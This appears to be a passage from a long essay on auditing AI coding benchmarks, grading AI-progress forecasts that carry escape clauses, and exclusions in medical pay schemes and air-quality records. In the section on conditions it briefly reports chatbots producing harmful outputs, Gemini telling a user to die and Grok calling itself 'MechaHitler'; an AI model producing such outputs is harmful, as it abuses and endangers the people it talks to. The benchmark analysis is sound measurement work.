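To check for incorrect patches that had passed, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks and regraded patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. *UTBoost* (2025) had already identified 169 wrongly passed patches on the same benchmark, and correcting their grades changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard.

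Stricter tests can introduce errors of their own. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 in which their new tests were tied to details of the original human patch. They revised or removed those tests, but the 19.78% figure still depends on how well they made these corrections.

METR made the opposite choice to OpenAI. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of the software projects reviewed only patches that had passed the automatic tests, and METR counted all other patches as rejected. The review could therefore lower a model's score but not raise it. METR thought it fairly reasonable to assume that the tests never fail a patch a maintainer would accept, but OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, gives reason to doubt that.

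An audit can look for both errors. For the data set described in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers used AI models to look for tests that were too strict and for wrong patches that passed. They added a stricter test only if the original human patch and every other patch they had not judged wrong passed it. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches judged wrong without seeing the verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were, so even a careful audit of passing patches leaves some verdicts in dispute.

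### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

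The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified a single space but whose hidden test required two. This time OpenAI also looked for tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, which is more than a quarter of those they considered broken. The agents judged it to be the main problem in only 4.1%. Nobody gave the same scrutiny to the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

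The totals alone don't show whether removing the broken tasks would raise or lower a model's score. A model with 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Removing the broken tasks would raise its score to 100% if it passed exactly 105 of them, but lower it to 338/482, or 70.1%, if it passed all 249 broken tasks. Correcting the score requires the model's result on each task.

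Researchers have since cleaned up the same 731 tasks in several ways. *One to More, More to One* (2026) deleted 113 and published the reason for each deletion, leaving a subset called Pro-618. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes another version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which revised 102 of 119 tasks with publicly reported problems, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired 391 tasks, discarded 89 and tightened the tests for all the rest, leaving 642. For that version, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the tasks that an automated audit had flagged. A score on "SWE-bench Pro" now means little without the name of the version.

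### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 repaired its faulty tasks and tested agents on both versions. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe combining users' complaints, records of past runs and reviews by AI agents, and leaving the final decision on each repair to the maintainers. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 16, the tests did not match the instructions. Twelve broke because something outside the benchmark changed, such as a software package or a web page, and eight had overly tight limits on time, memory or other resources. Some tasks had more than one defect.

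Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 combinations of a model and agent software on the old version and on the repaired one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking changed little. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays exactly the same. With n agents, and d as the number of places each one moves, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

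The result was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979. For 19 agents, that corresponds to a typical move of about 1.6 places, and no agent moved more than three.

The order stayed stable partly because the agents' scores were so far apart, although one practical conclusion reversed. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists 14 of the combinations, which scored from 36.9% to 79.1% on the repaired version. Similar repairs could easily reorder the leaders on a leaderboard where they are only a point or two apart.

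| Model and agent software | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with Codex CLI | 76.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini with Terminus 2 | 37.8% | 36.9% |

Someone choosing software to run Claude Opus 4.6 would have picked Terminus 2 based on the old version, where it led Claude Code by five points, but Claude Code leads by six points on the repaired version.

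Much of the improvement came from five tasks, whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%, mostly because the maintainers had corrected tests that rejected valid solutions. Those five account for about 63% of all the changes in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Other repairs made tasks stricter, and the two weakest of the 19 agents lost points overall. Weak agents also had less to gain, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones that they would rarely solve, repaired or not. Deleting tasks that an agent failed could not have lowered its score.

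### Repairing or deleting

Deleting the 28 tasks would have left 61. The margin of error on a score would have grown by about 21%, and the benchmark would have lost 19 hard tasks. Repair avoids both problems, but it takes longer and gives the repairer more choices. Some fixes that users proposed for Terminal-Bench loosened a test until a particular answer passed, without correcting the underlying fault.

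Buchanan and colleagues limited that freedom with fixed rules. When a resource limit was too tight, they generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. If a repair made a task easier or harder, they recorded the change and did not adjust the task to restore its old pass rate, which would have meant choosing the result themselves.

Automatic audits are not yet accurate enough to delete tasks without human review. Buchanan and colleagues report that their system caught 71.4% of the 28 repaired tasks, and that 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were among those 28. Those rates correspond to 35 flags, 20 of them correct. Deleting every flagged task would have removed 15 that the maintainers left alone and kept eight that they repaired.

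Those figures may overstate the system's performance, because it had helped choose the repairs. In a fairer test on another benchmark, the maintainers reviewed 34 randomly chosen tasks by hand, including some the system had not flagged. They confirmed 12 of the system's 14 flags but also found defects it had missed, such as a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers.

Deletion is still the better choice when nobody can repair a task, or when its solution is public and models may have learned it. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public. When it is unclear which tasks are faulty, evaluators can show how much the results depend on which ones they remove. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculates two leaderboards, first excluding every flagged task and then excluding only those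 with major defects.

### Tasks that every model solves

Benchmark maintainers also delete tasks that work but have become too easy. In version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, the maintainers dropped two "saturated" tasks, which they define as tasks that every model in the latest generation solves five times out of five. Such tasks cost money to run and no longer help distinguish the leading models.

Deleting them lowers scores and widens the gaps between models. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 tasks. Models A and B solve the same 40 easy ones, and model C, which is older, solves only 30 of those.

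| Model | All 100 tasks | Without the 40 easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40/60 = 67% |
| B | 70% | 30/60 = 50% |
| C | 60% | 30/60 = 50% |

A's lead over B grows from 10 points to 17, although A still solves ten more tasks than B. C now ties with B because all the tasks on which C did worse than B were deleted. Choosing which tasks to delete by whether the latest models solve them therefore doesn't change the order of those models, but it can make older or weaker ones look better than they are. The benchmark also can no longer show whether a new model has become worse at easy tasks.

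Deleting tasks also doesn't help when a benchmark can no longer distinguish the leading entries. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench Verified and found no statistically significant difference within any pair. If two entries differ on five tasks out of 500, deleting 400 that both solve widens the gap from one percentage point to five, but the evidence is still the same five tasks. Vals AI archived SWE-bench Verified and stopped running it on new models.

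### Which old results still count

After a task is deleted, anyone with the result for each task can recalculate old scores without new runs. A repaired task usually needs new runs, unless the repair affected only the grading. Terminal-Bench's maintainers ask for new runs even after a deletion, but let old results stand when they have only updated the documentation or pinned the version of an outside package.

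A developer that ran only its own model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and compared it with rivals' scores on 2.0 could gain up to 12 points from the repairs alone. Epoch AI faced a similar problem in February 2026, when it upgraded its agent software and raised its token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly. It re-ran the most important models, and its default chart now shows only results from the new version. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out the models that Epoch AI did not re-run.

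Some models are no longer available to run. OpenAI, for example, scheduled GPT-4.5 Preview for withdrawal from its developer service in July 2025. An evaluator could try to convert such a model's old score, using systems that have run on both versions. For the 19 agents on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues fitted this line:

New score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

A model that scored 50% on the old version would get an estimated 54.1% on the new one. But the same line predicts 62.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code, which scored 70.1%. An error of almost eight points is larger than many of the differences people look for on a leaderboard, so it is safer to keep the old score unchanged and label it with the old version.

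## Judging AI-progress predictions that come with escape clauses

People whose predictions about AI have failed often ask graders to exclude those predictions. They may blame a war, a new law or a chip shortage for making progress slower than they predicted, or say that nobody could have foreseen the breakthrough that made it faster. Some of these reasons are fair, but others would excuse any failed forecast.

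### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events for almost 20 years. When a forecast failed, the experts often argued that an outside shock had intervened, that the event had almost happened, or that they were wrong only about the timing.

Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, reports two studies of how professional observers of world politics judge claims that something almost happened. Both studies also measured how strongly each person preferred firm answers and simple explanations. In one study, the experts considered moments when history might have taken a different course. They tended to reject a near miss if accepting it would have undermined their preferred explanation of the past. For example, someone who thinks nuclear deterrence is reliable might deny that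 the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in war.

The other study dealt with conditional forecasts. Its experts readily accepted claims that another outcome had nearly happened when those claims protected a forecast from refutation. For example, someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power might stress how close the 1991 coup came to succeeding. Both habits were strongest among people who wanted firm and simple answers.

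Believing in near misses is reasonable, since some coups do fail narrowly, but forecasters shouldn't accept them only when they help their own case. Tetlock found this tendency across groups of experts, which is a reason to check such excuses but doesn't make any particular one false.

Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds after a surprise with the change prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of the results from Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% of the prescribed amount. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, moved 19%, and in some exercises moved in the wrong direction.

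To see what those percentages mean, suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives some event a 90% chance, while the rival theory gives it 30%. The event doesn't happen. The expert's confidence in the theory should now be:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 36%

An expert who moved 59% of the way from 80% to 36% would still be 54% sure of the theory. One who moved 19% of the way would be 72% sure, close to the original 80%.

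If a war would have prevented the event under either theory, the event's failure to happen is no evidence against the expert's theory, and the expert should still be 80% confident in it. How much the expert should lower that figure therefore depends on whether the excuse is true. Graders need both the forecast and its conditions in writing because memory is unreliable. Many of Tetlock's experts recalled giving higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had.

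### Conditions, provisos and excuses

A forecaster might write in advance that AI will do most programming by the end of 2027 "barring war or new regulation". Graders can score this conditional forecast if they can tell whether the condition held. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed a similar condition for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, asking for a "stay of execution" if a nuclear war came first. The reader made the request before the deadline and named an event that everyone would notice, but did not say whether a war would cancel the prediction or only postpone it, or how long a postponement would last.

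Even a condition written in advance can be hard to apply. *AI 2027* predicted that in real use there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote limited the prediction to behaviour that users had not encouraged. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". AI Futures Project lists this as a potential counterexample but leaves it undecided, because users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it. The footnote did not cover such mixed cases, and a sentence stating that they count would have settled the question.

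A forecaster who says only "other things being equal" has not stated a condition that anyone can check. Something else always changes, so a forecaster who decides afterwards which changes matter can excuse any failed prediction.

Philosophers have the same difficulty with scientific laws that hold only when nothing interferes. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey argued in *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (1995) that such a law still has content if the cause of each exception also explains something else. Air resistance explains why a feather falls more slowly than a stone, and also explains why parachutes work. By the same standard, a forecaster who blames a chip shortage for a late AI model should be able to point to higher chip prices, longer delivery times, or delays at companies that nobody had made predictions about.

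An excuse first offered after a forecast fails is the weakest of the three, even when its facts are correct, because the forecaster could have mentioned the risk when giving the number. Graders can record the excuse as an explanation, but the original forecast should keep its score.

### Scoring the condition as well as the prediction

A forecaster who attaches a condition to a prediction should give both the probability that the condition fails and the probability that the event happens if the condition holds. Without the first probability, nobody can tell a careful forecaster from one who ignores most of what can go wrong.

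Suppose an optimist and a sceptic forecast the same ten AI milestones and agree beforehand on what would count as a shock for each milestone. For every milestone, the optimist gives a 5% chance of a shock and a 90% chance of success if there is no shock. The sceptic gives 30% and 75%. Shocks then prevent four of the milestones, and five of the other six happen.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
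| Brier score for success, six milestones without a shock | 0.143 | 0.146 |
| Brier score for shocks, all ten milestones | 0.363 | 0.250 |
| Number of shocks expected | 0.5 | 3 |
| Number of shocks that happened | 4 | 4 |

If graders dropped the four milestones affected by a shock, the optimist would come out slightly ahead. But the optimist expected shocks to affect about one milestone in 20, and they affected four of the ten. If the shocks were independent, a 5% risk per milestone would produce four or more in ten only about one time in 1,000.

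People who relied on the forecasts also needed the missing probability of a shock. Since a shock rules out success here, the optimist's overall chance of success per milestone was 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, and the sceptic's was 0.70 × 0.75, or about 53%. Half of the milestones happened, but a reader who heard only "90%, barring shocks" would have planned for nine in ten.

Graders can add the two penalties for each milestone and keep the incentive to be honest, because the shock forecast always counts and the conditional forecast counts only when its condition holds. The totals average 0.45 for the optimist and 0.34 for the sceptic. One war could have caused all four shocks, in which case the four failed conditions are much weaker evidence against the optimist.

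Many shocks only slow progress. Export controls, for example, might cut the chance of reaching a milestone from 75% to 40%. Forecasters can then give a third number, the chance of reaching the milestone if the shock happens, and graders can score the forecast for whichever case occurs, so no forecast has to be dropped.

### Late or never

The timing defence has a similar remedy, which is to ask forecasters for the probability that the event will have happened by each of several dates. A forecaster who names a single date gets the same result whether the event comes a month late or never, which is harsh on near misses and tempts graders to be lenient.

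Suppose one forecaster gives an AI milestone a 70% chance by August, 85% by December and 95% by the following June. A more cautious forecaster gives 20%, 40% and 60%. The table gives the average of the three Brier scores.

| When the milestone happens | Fast forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| November | 0.172 | 0.187 |
| Not by June | 0.705 | 0.187 |

The fast forecaster was wrong about August but still wins narrowly if the milestone arrives in November, and loses heavily if it doesn't arrive at all. The forecaster's own probabilities determine how much credit they get for being "only off on the timing".

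### What "unforeseeable" has to mean

People call an event "unforeseeable" to mean either that nobody predicted its details, which is true of almost every event, or that nobody could have allowed for anything like it. Only the second would excuse a forecaster. Four questions help to tell the two claims apart.

**Did anyone give it a probability beforehand?** In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The speed-up was a big surprise, but their model had included it as a possibility. They treated the surprise as a fault in the model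 and looked for the cause, which hedgehogs tend not to do.

**Does this kind of event have a base rate?** Laws and supply problems are common enough to have one, even though nobody can foresee a particular law or factory fire. If a type of disruption has a 10% chance of happening in any year, it has a 27% chance of happening at least once during a three-year forecast. The base rate of nuclear war is harder to estimate because there is so little history, but excluding war also changes the forecast less. If a milestone has a 60% chance overall and can't happen after a nuclear war, excluding a 1% risk of war raises the best forecast only to 60.6%. Excluding a 25% risk of regulation that would block the milestone raises it to 80%.

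**Is there evidence for the interference apart from the failed prediction?** Pietroski and Rey require such evidence, and the case of SWE-bench Verified shows that meeting this requirement takes two steps. *AI 2027* predicted that AI systems would solve 85% of this benchmark's software tasks by mid-2025, and survey respondents predicted 88% by the end of that year. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. The forecasters could have blamed faulty tasks, and OpenAI's later audit found faults in at least 82 of the 500.

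But showing that the faults existed doesn't show that they caused the miss. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had limited scores to 80%, partly because the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97%. Memorised answers may account for some of that gain, but the tasks clearly allowed a higher score than any single model had achieved in 2025.

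**Would the forecaster have asked for the same exclusion if the event had helped?** An exclusion that applies to bad luck should also apply to good luck. For example, a forecaster who expected a new model by June might blame export controls for its delay and want the forecast excluded. If a government subsidy for chips had instead brought the model out early, the same forecaster would probably have taken full credit.

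The choice of measure can raise the same question. *AI 2027* expected public attention to AI to rise, but the survey it relied on has shown no change. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) called this their biggest predictive error. They also wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. They may well be right that the survey was a poor measure, but they would have had little reason to question it if it had shown a jump, so they were right to keep the miss in the record.

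### The superforecasters and the mathematics medal

Sceptics have their own version of the shock defence, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a good test of it. In 2022 the tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions.

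| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

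Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were much further off. The table is evidence against the excuse that nobody in 2022 could have foreseen how quickly language models would improve, because experts forecasting at the same time in the same tournament gave these outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Even the superforecasters thought the Olympiad gold was possible, giving it about one chance in 43, so their miss should be scored.

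How strongly the four results count against them is less clear. Each result alone favours the experts by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplying the factors gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but all four depended on how fast AI improved. If the four results reflect a single surprise about the speed of progress, the combined factor is closer to three.

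By contrast, both groups in the tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, and here the experts did worse. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

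Someone who expects technology to disappoint would have done well on hydrogen and badly on AI. Excluding the AI results as a freak breakthrough would remove that person's errors from the score, and excluding the climate results as a freak slowdown would remove an enthusiast's. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, so either exclusion could easily determine which group seems better. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks to humanity, so neither side can use its short-term record to settle that argument.

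Sceptical forecasts that are still open differ in how easily the forecaster could avoid being marked wrong. *AI 2027* predicts that by July 2027 AI will make it possible to produce a video game of 2025 quality in a month. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that this will not happen, which people could check once they agreed on what counts as 2025 quality. It also predicts that language models will still make basic mistakes that no five-year-old would make, which one silly answer from an otherwise brilliant system would be enough to confirm.

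Another escape clause lets a forecaster reclassify a success so that it doesn't count against the prediction. A commenter on the newsletter Second Thoughts argues that language models are inherently limited and that superhuman intelligence will need different approaches. If superhuman systems arrive, the commenter can call whatever is new in them a different approach. To make this a forecast, the commenter would have to say now which modified versions of today's systems would still count as language models.

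### Five gradings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, describes AI transforming its own development during 2027. Its many dates and numbers make it unusually easy to check, but people who graded it within 16 months of publication reached quite different verdicts, partly because they counted different things.

The earliest check, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (July 2025), looked only at numerical predictions and found two due by "mid-2025". The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was about 75%, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, where the best score was 45.2%. The post suggested that progress might be taking twice as long as predicted.

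A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that "mid-2025" was supposed to mean the end of August, but admitted never making that clear and accepted that waiting until then would probably not change the verdict. This was right for SWE-bench Verified, where the best score for the period was still 74.5%. The scenario had assumed a starting point of 72%, so the score rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain.

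A commenter on the July post warned that OSWorld had grading faults and that scores might level off at around 70%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI. That was well above both the 65% that *AI 2027* had predicted for August and the 60% that the median respondent in the 2025 survey had predicted for December. The scenario therefore looked too fast in summer, while the survey looked too slow by winter. Dated probabilities would have captured both errors, which a verdict of "missed" or "vindicated" does not.

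*Checking in on AI-2027*, from the autumn of 2025, nevertheless considered the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and put progress about a month behind. With a benchmark still ten points short, that verdict is hard to justify without giving more weight to the scenario's descriptions. Some of those were easy to get right, and AI Futures Project itself notes that its account of how companies train models was already true when it published. A prediction that was already true when it was made should not count as a success, and graders can exclude it without looking at any later outcome.

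In February 2026, the authors graded their own predictions and estimated that measurable progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Two of the entries show how much the result can depend on which predicted path is used. For METR's time horizon (at 80% success), progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path on their published graph, which contained an error. The model's path is a better test of the model, but readers saw the graph, so the lower figure also belongs in the public record.

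The other entry concerns "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. The post on Second Thoughts took the authors' grading to mean that uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted. Two authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the starting uplift. As an invented example, suppose they had thought that AI was speeding up research by 30% and would reach 60% by the end of the year, but later decided that it went from 5% to 35%. Uplift rose by the 30 points they predicted, but measured from their original estimate of 30%, it gained only 5 points, or 17% of the predicted rise.

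Kokotajlo argued, correctly, that this is very different from progress being 17% as fast as expected. But the starting point was part of the forecast too, and anyone who relied on it would have expected far more help from AI than there was. The authors kept the low figure and explained it, which is better than replacing it with a more flattering one.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone with no connection to the forecasters, sorted 53 predictions by status in April 2026. Its grading was more generous than one would expect from the numbers alone.

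| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 of the 53, or 51%. Leaving out "emerging" and "not yet testable" raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. The categories also build in the timing defence, because they include "confirmed" but not "failed", so a prediction can at worst fall behind. An early count also tends to favour the scenario, because a prediction may come true at any time but can fail only once its date has passed.

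The tracker does publish the evidence against each prediction, and its author concedes that most of the predictions about AI capabilities were running late. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, uses a stricter design. It marks one claim, that secrecy would give American companies a lasting lead, as "Wrong". With 18 months to go, it leaves "AGI by 2027" as "Open" and gives no credit for being on track.

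### A regrade with fewer predictions and a new condition

In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. AI progress had probably sped up, but they had also removed old predictions from the list, in particular the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing figures for late 2025.

Dropping the SWE-bench miss would tend to raise the average, while dropping the computing figures could have lowered it, since most of those had been on pace in February. The removals make sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, because a score from mid-2025 is out of date. They are less suited to judging how good the forecasters were. A record of that should keep the February grades for predictions that had already fallen due and add the new grades.

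*AI 2027* described one path in detail without giving each step a probability, so graders can use a pace figure to say how far events have strayed from that path, but they can't work out a Brier score. Its authors' median dates were also later than 2027, at roughly 2028 to 2033 according to the co-author who answered the July 2025 post.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's separate forecasts are easier to hold them to. They have revised these in both directions, which shows they were not just defending an old position. Their forecast dates moved later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

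In August the authors also made every forecast from then on conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the authors had assumed they did not. Stating the condition was an improvement, but the earlier forecasts are still hard to score. If a law had delayed AI in the meantime, nobody could say whether the delay should count against them.

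The new condition in the November update, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is also hard to check. Companies always make some choices that slow them down, so it's unclear how much delay would violate it. Under that condition, the update predicts that AI will surpass the best human researchers at some point in 2027. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In a checkable version, the condition might fail if any of the three leading developers stops training new models for three months because of a law, an agreement or its own safety policy.

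The probability of a slowdown matters more here than in most forecasts, because the authors argue that it is urgent to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. If people act on the warning, the condition fails and the prediction goes unscored. The authors would welcome that outcome, but it would be no evidence either way about whether they were right. If they now gave a probability for such a slowdown, such as 20% by the end of 2027, readers could at least score that part.

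As of early December 2026, nobody can count the scenario as a success or a failure, because its main prediction, a superhuman coder, is not due until March 2027 on the central path. Anyone can check the smaller predictions along the way.

### When the test disappears

An AI prediction can also end without an answer because the measure it named no longer exists. The 2025 survey included four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. The one about persuasion resolved as N/A after OpenAI dropped that category, and the company raised its ratings in the other three.

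The median respondent had given persuasion a 40% chance. On the three questions that counted, the median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65% have an average Brier score of 0.258. The persuasion question could also be resolved literally as No, because OpenAI never raised the rating, and this would improve the average to 0.233. If OpenAI had kept the category and raised the rating, the average would have been 0.283. Resolving the question as N/A gives an average between these two and looks reasonable, but it may not be neutral. OpenAI controlled both the rating and the list of categories, and its reasons for dropping persuasion could be related to the rating it would have given.

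This is hard to call unforeseeable, because the question depended on a company's 2023 policy and companies revise their policies. The organisers could have asked for the probability that the category would survive the year, as well as the probability that its rating would rise if it did. They could then have scored the first forecast when the category vanished.

Sometimes a result covers only part of a test. The survey also asked about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. The median forecast was 1.1, and the question resolved at 1.13, but that top result, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covered only five of the seven problems. The problems' estimated maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53, so the two missing ones could have changed the average noticeably. Epoch AI adds that stronger models might have scored higher if anyone had tested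 them, which would make the forecast too low.

One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Bostrom might decline to answer, or say that the term has lost its meaning. Unless the rules already cover this, the organisers should announce well before 2030 whether his silence would count as No. If they wait until AI systems are so capable that the answer seems obvious, either choice will seem to favour one side.

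## Keeping exclusions from hiding a poor record

Doctors and governments, like forecasters and AI companies, can gain when a bad result drops out of an average. English family doctors could leave patients out of the figures that set part of their pay, and US states can ask to have smoky days removed from the record used to decide whether their air meets legal standards. Both schemes are about 20 years old, so there is good evidence on how people use an exclusion that is worth money.

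### Patients whom English doctors could leave out

In 2004 the UK began to pay family practices partly by the share of their patients who received recommended care, such as treatment that kept blood pressure below a target. Practices could leave some patients out of this calculation, which the scheme called "exception reporting". *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* lists some permitted reasons: a patient already takes the highest dose they can tolerate, has ignored three invitations, or is terminally ill. It defends the exclusions as a way to avoid penalising doctors for things only the patient controls. Without them, a practice would also have a financial reason to press a drug on someone who reacts badly to it.

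The exclusions can also raise a practice's pay without improving anyone's care. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, controls it in 70 of them, and needs 80% for full payment. If it excludes 13 of the other 30, its score becomes 70/87, or just over 80%.

Healthcare Economist's *Pay for Performance Programs in the United Kingdom* (2009) quotes a study of the scheme's first year by Tim Doran and others. The median practice excluded 6% of its patients. A practice's exclusion rate predicted its reported achievement better than anything else the researchers examined, and each extra 1% of exclusions was associated with 0.31% more reported achievement. A few practices seemed to have scored highly by excluding large numbers of patients.

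That figure of 0.31 is consistent with honest exclusions alone or with a mixture of honest exclusions and padding. It would have been about zero if practices had excluded patients at random, and about 0.8 if practices that succeeded with 80% of their patients had excluded only failures. Assuming that the practices were otherwise alike, 0.31 means that roughly half of the excluded patients would have met the targets. Honest exclusions alone would produce something like this, because patients who cannot take a drug tend to miss the target.

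Doran's team concluded in a 2008 study that exclusions improved the scheme and that practices rarely used them to disguise missed targets, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008). The pattern across targets is consistent with that. Practices excluded the fewest patients from targets that only required a measurement and the most from targets that required a treatment, and doctors have more good reasons to withhold a drug than to skip a blood-pressure reading. But treatment targets may also be harder to meet, so the pattern doesn't rule out some gaming.

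Even honest exclusions made the figures a poor measure of how many patients received care. *Mind the gap!* compared the share of the maximum payment that each practice earned with the share of its eligible patients who got the recommended care. The payment share was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, and more than 25 points higher on nine of the targets. Practices could earn full payment without treating everyone, which accounted for 52% of the gap. The study names exception reporting as the other cause.

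*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a 2025 review of earlier reviews, reports that the excluded patients were also slightly more likely than the rest to be old, poor or suffering from several illnesses, and more likely to die within a year. The official score was therefore a weaker guide than it seemed to how a practice treated its sickest patients.

Researchers could find this out because practices kept the excluded patients on their registers and recorded a reason for leaving them out. The study of blood pressure and deprivation put the excluded patients back into the calculation. *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2012) examined the reasons given by 8,229 practices. *Are different groups of patients with stroke more likely to be excluded* found that patients recorded as "unsuitable" were more often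 older, female or diagnosed with dementia, while those who had refused or not answered letters were more often younger or from poorer parts of Scotland. A doctor has little influence over whether a patient has dementia, but the number of patients who answer a letter may depend on how hard the practice tries to reach them.

The scheme's checks were weaker than its records. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis*, a study of Scottish practices, points out that they could exclude any number of patients and that nobody knew how well the inspections worked.

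### Days that US states can remove from the record

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges an area's ozone by its fourth-worst day of each year, averaged over three years. The average must not exceed 0.070 parts per million. Suppose an area's fourth-worst days measured 0.069, 0.070 and 0.074. The average is 0.071, so the area fails. If the state can remove two smoky days from the top of the third year's list, the sixth-worst day becomes the fourth-worst. If that day measured 0.070, the average falls below 0.070 and the area passes.

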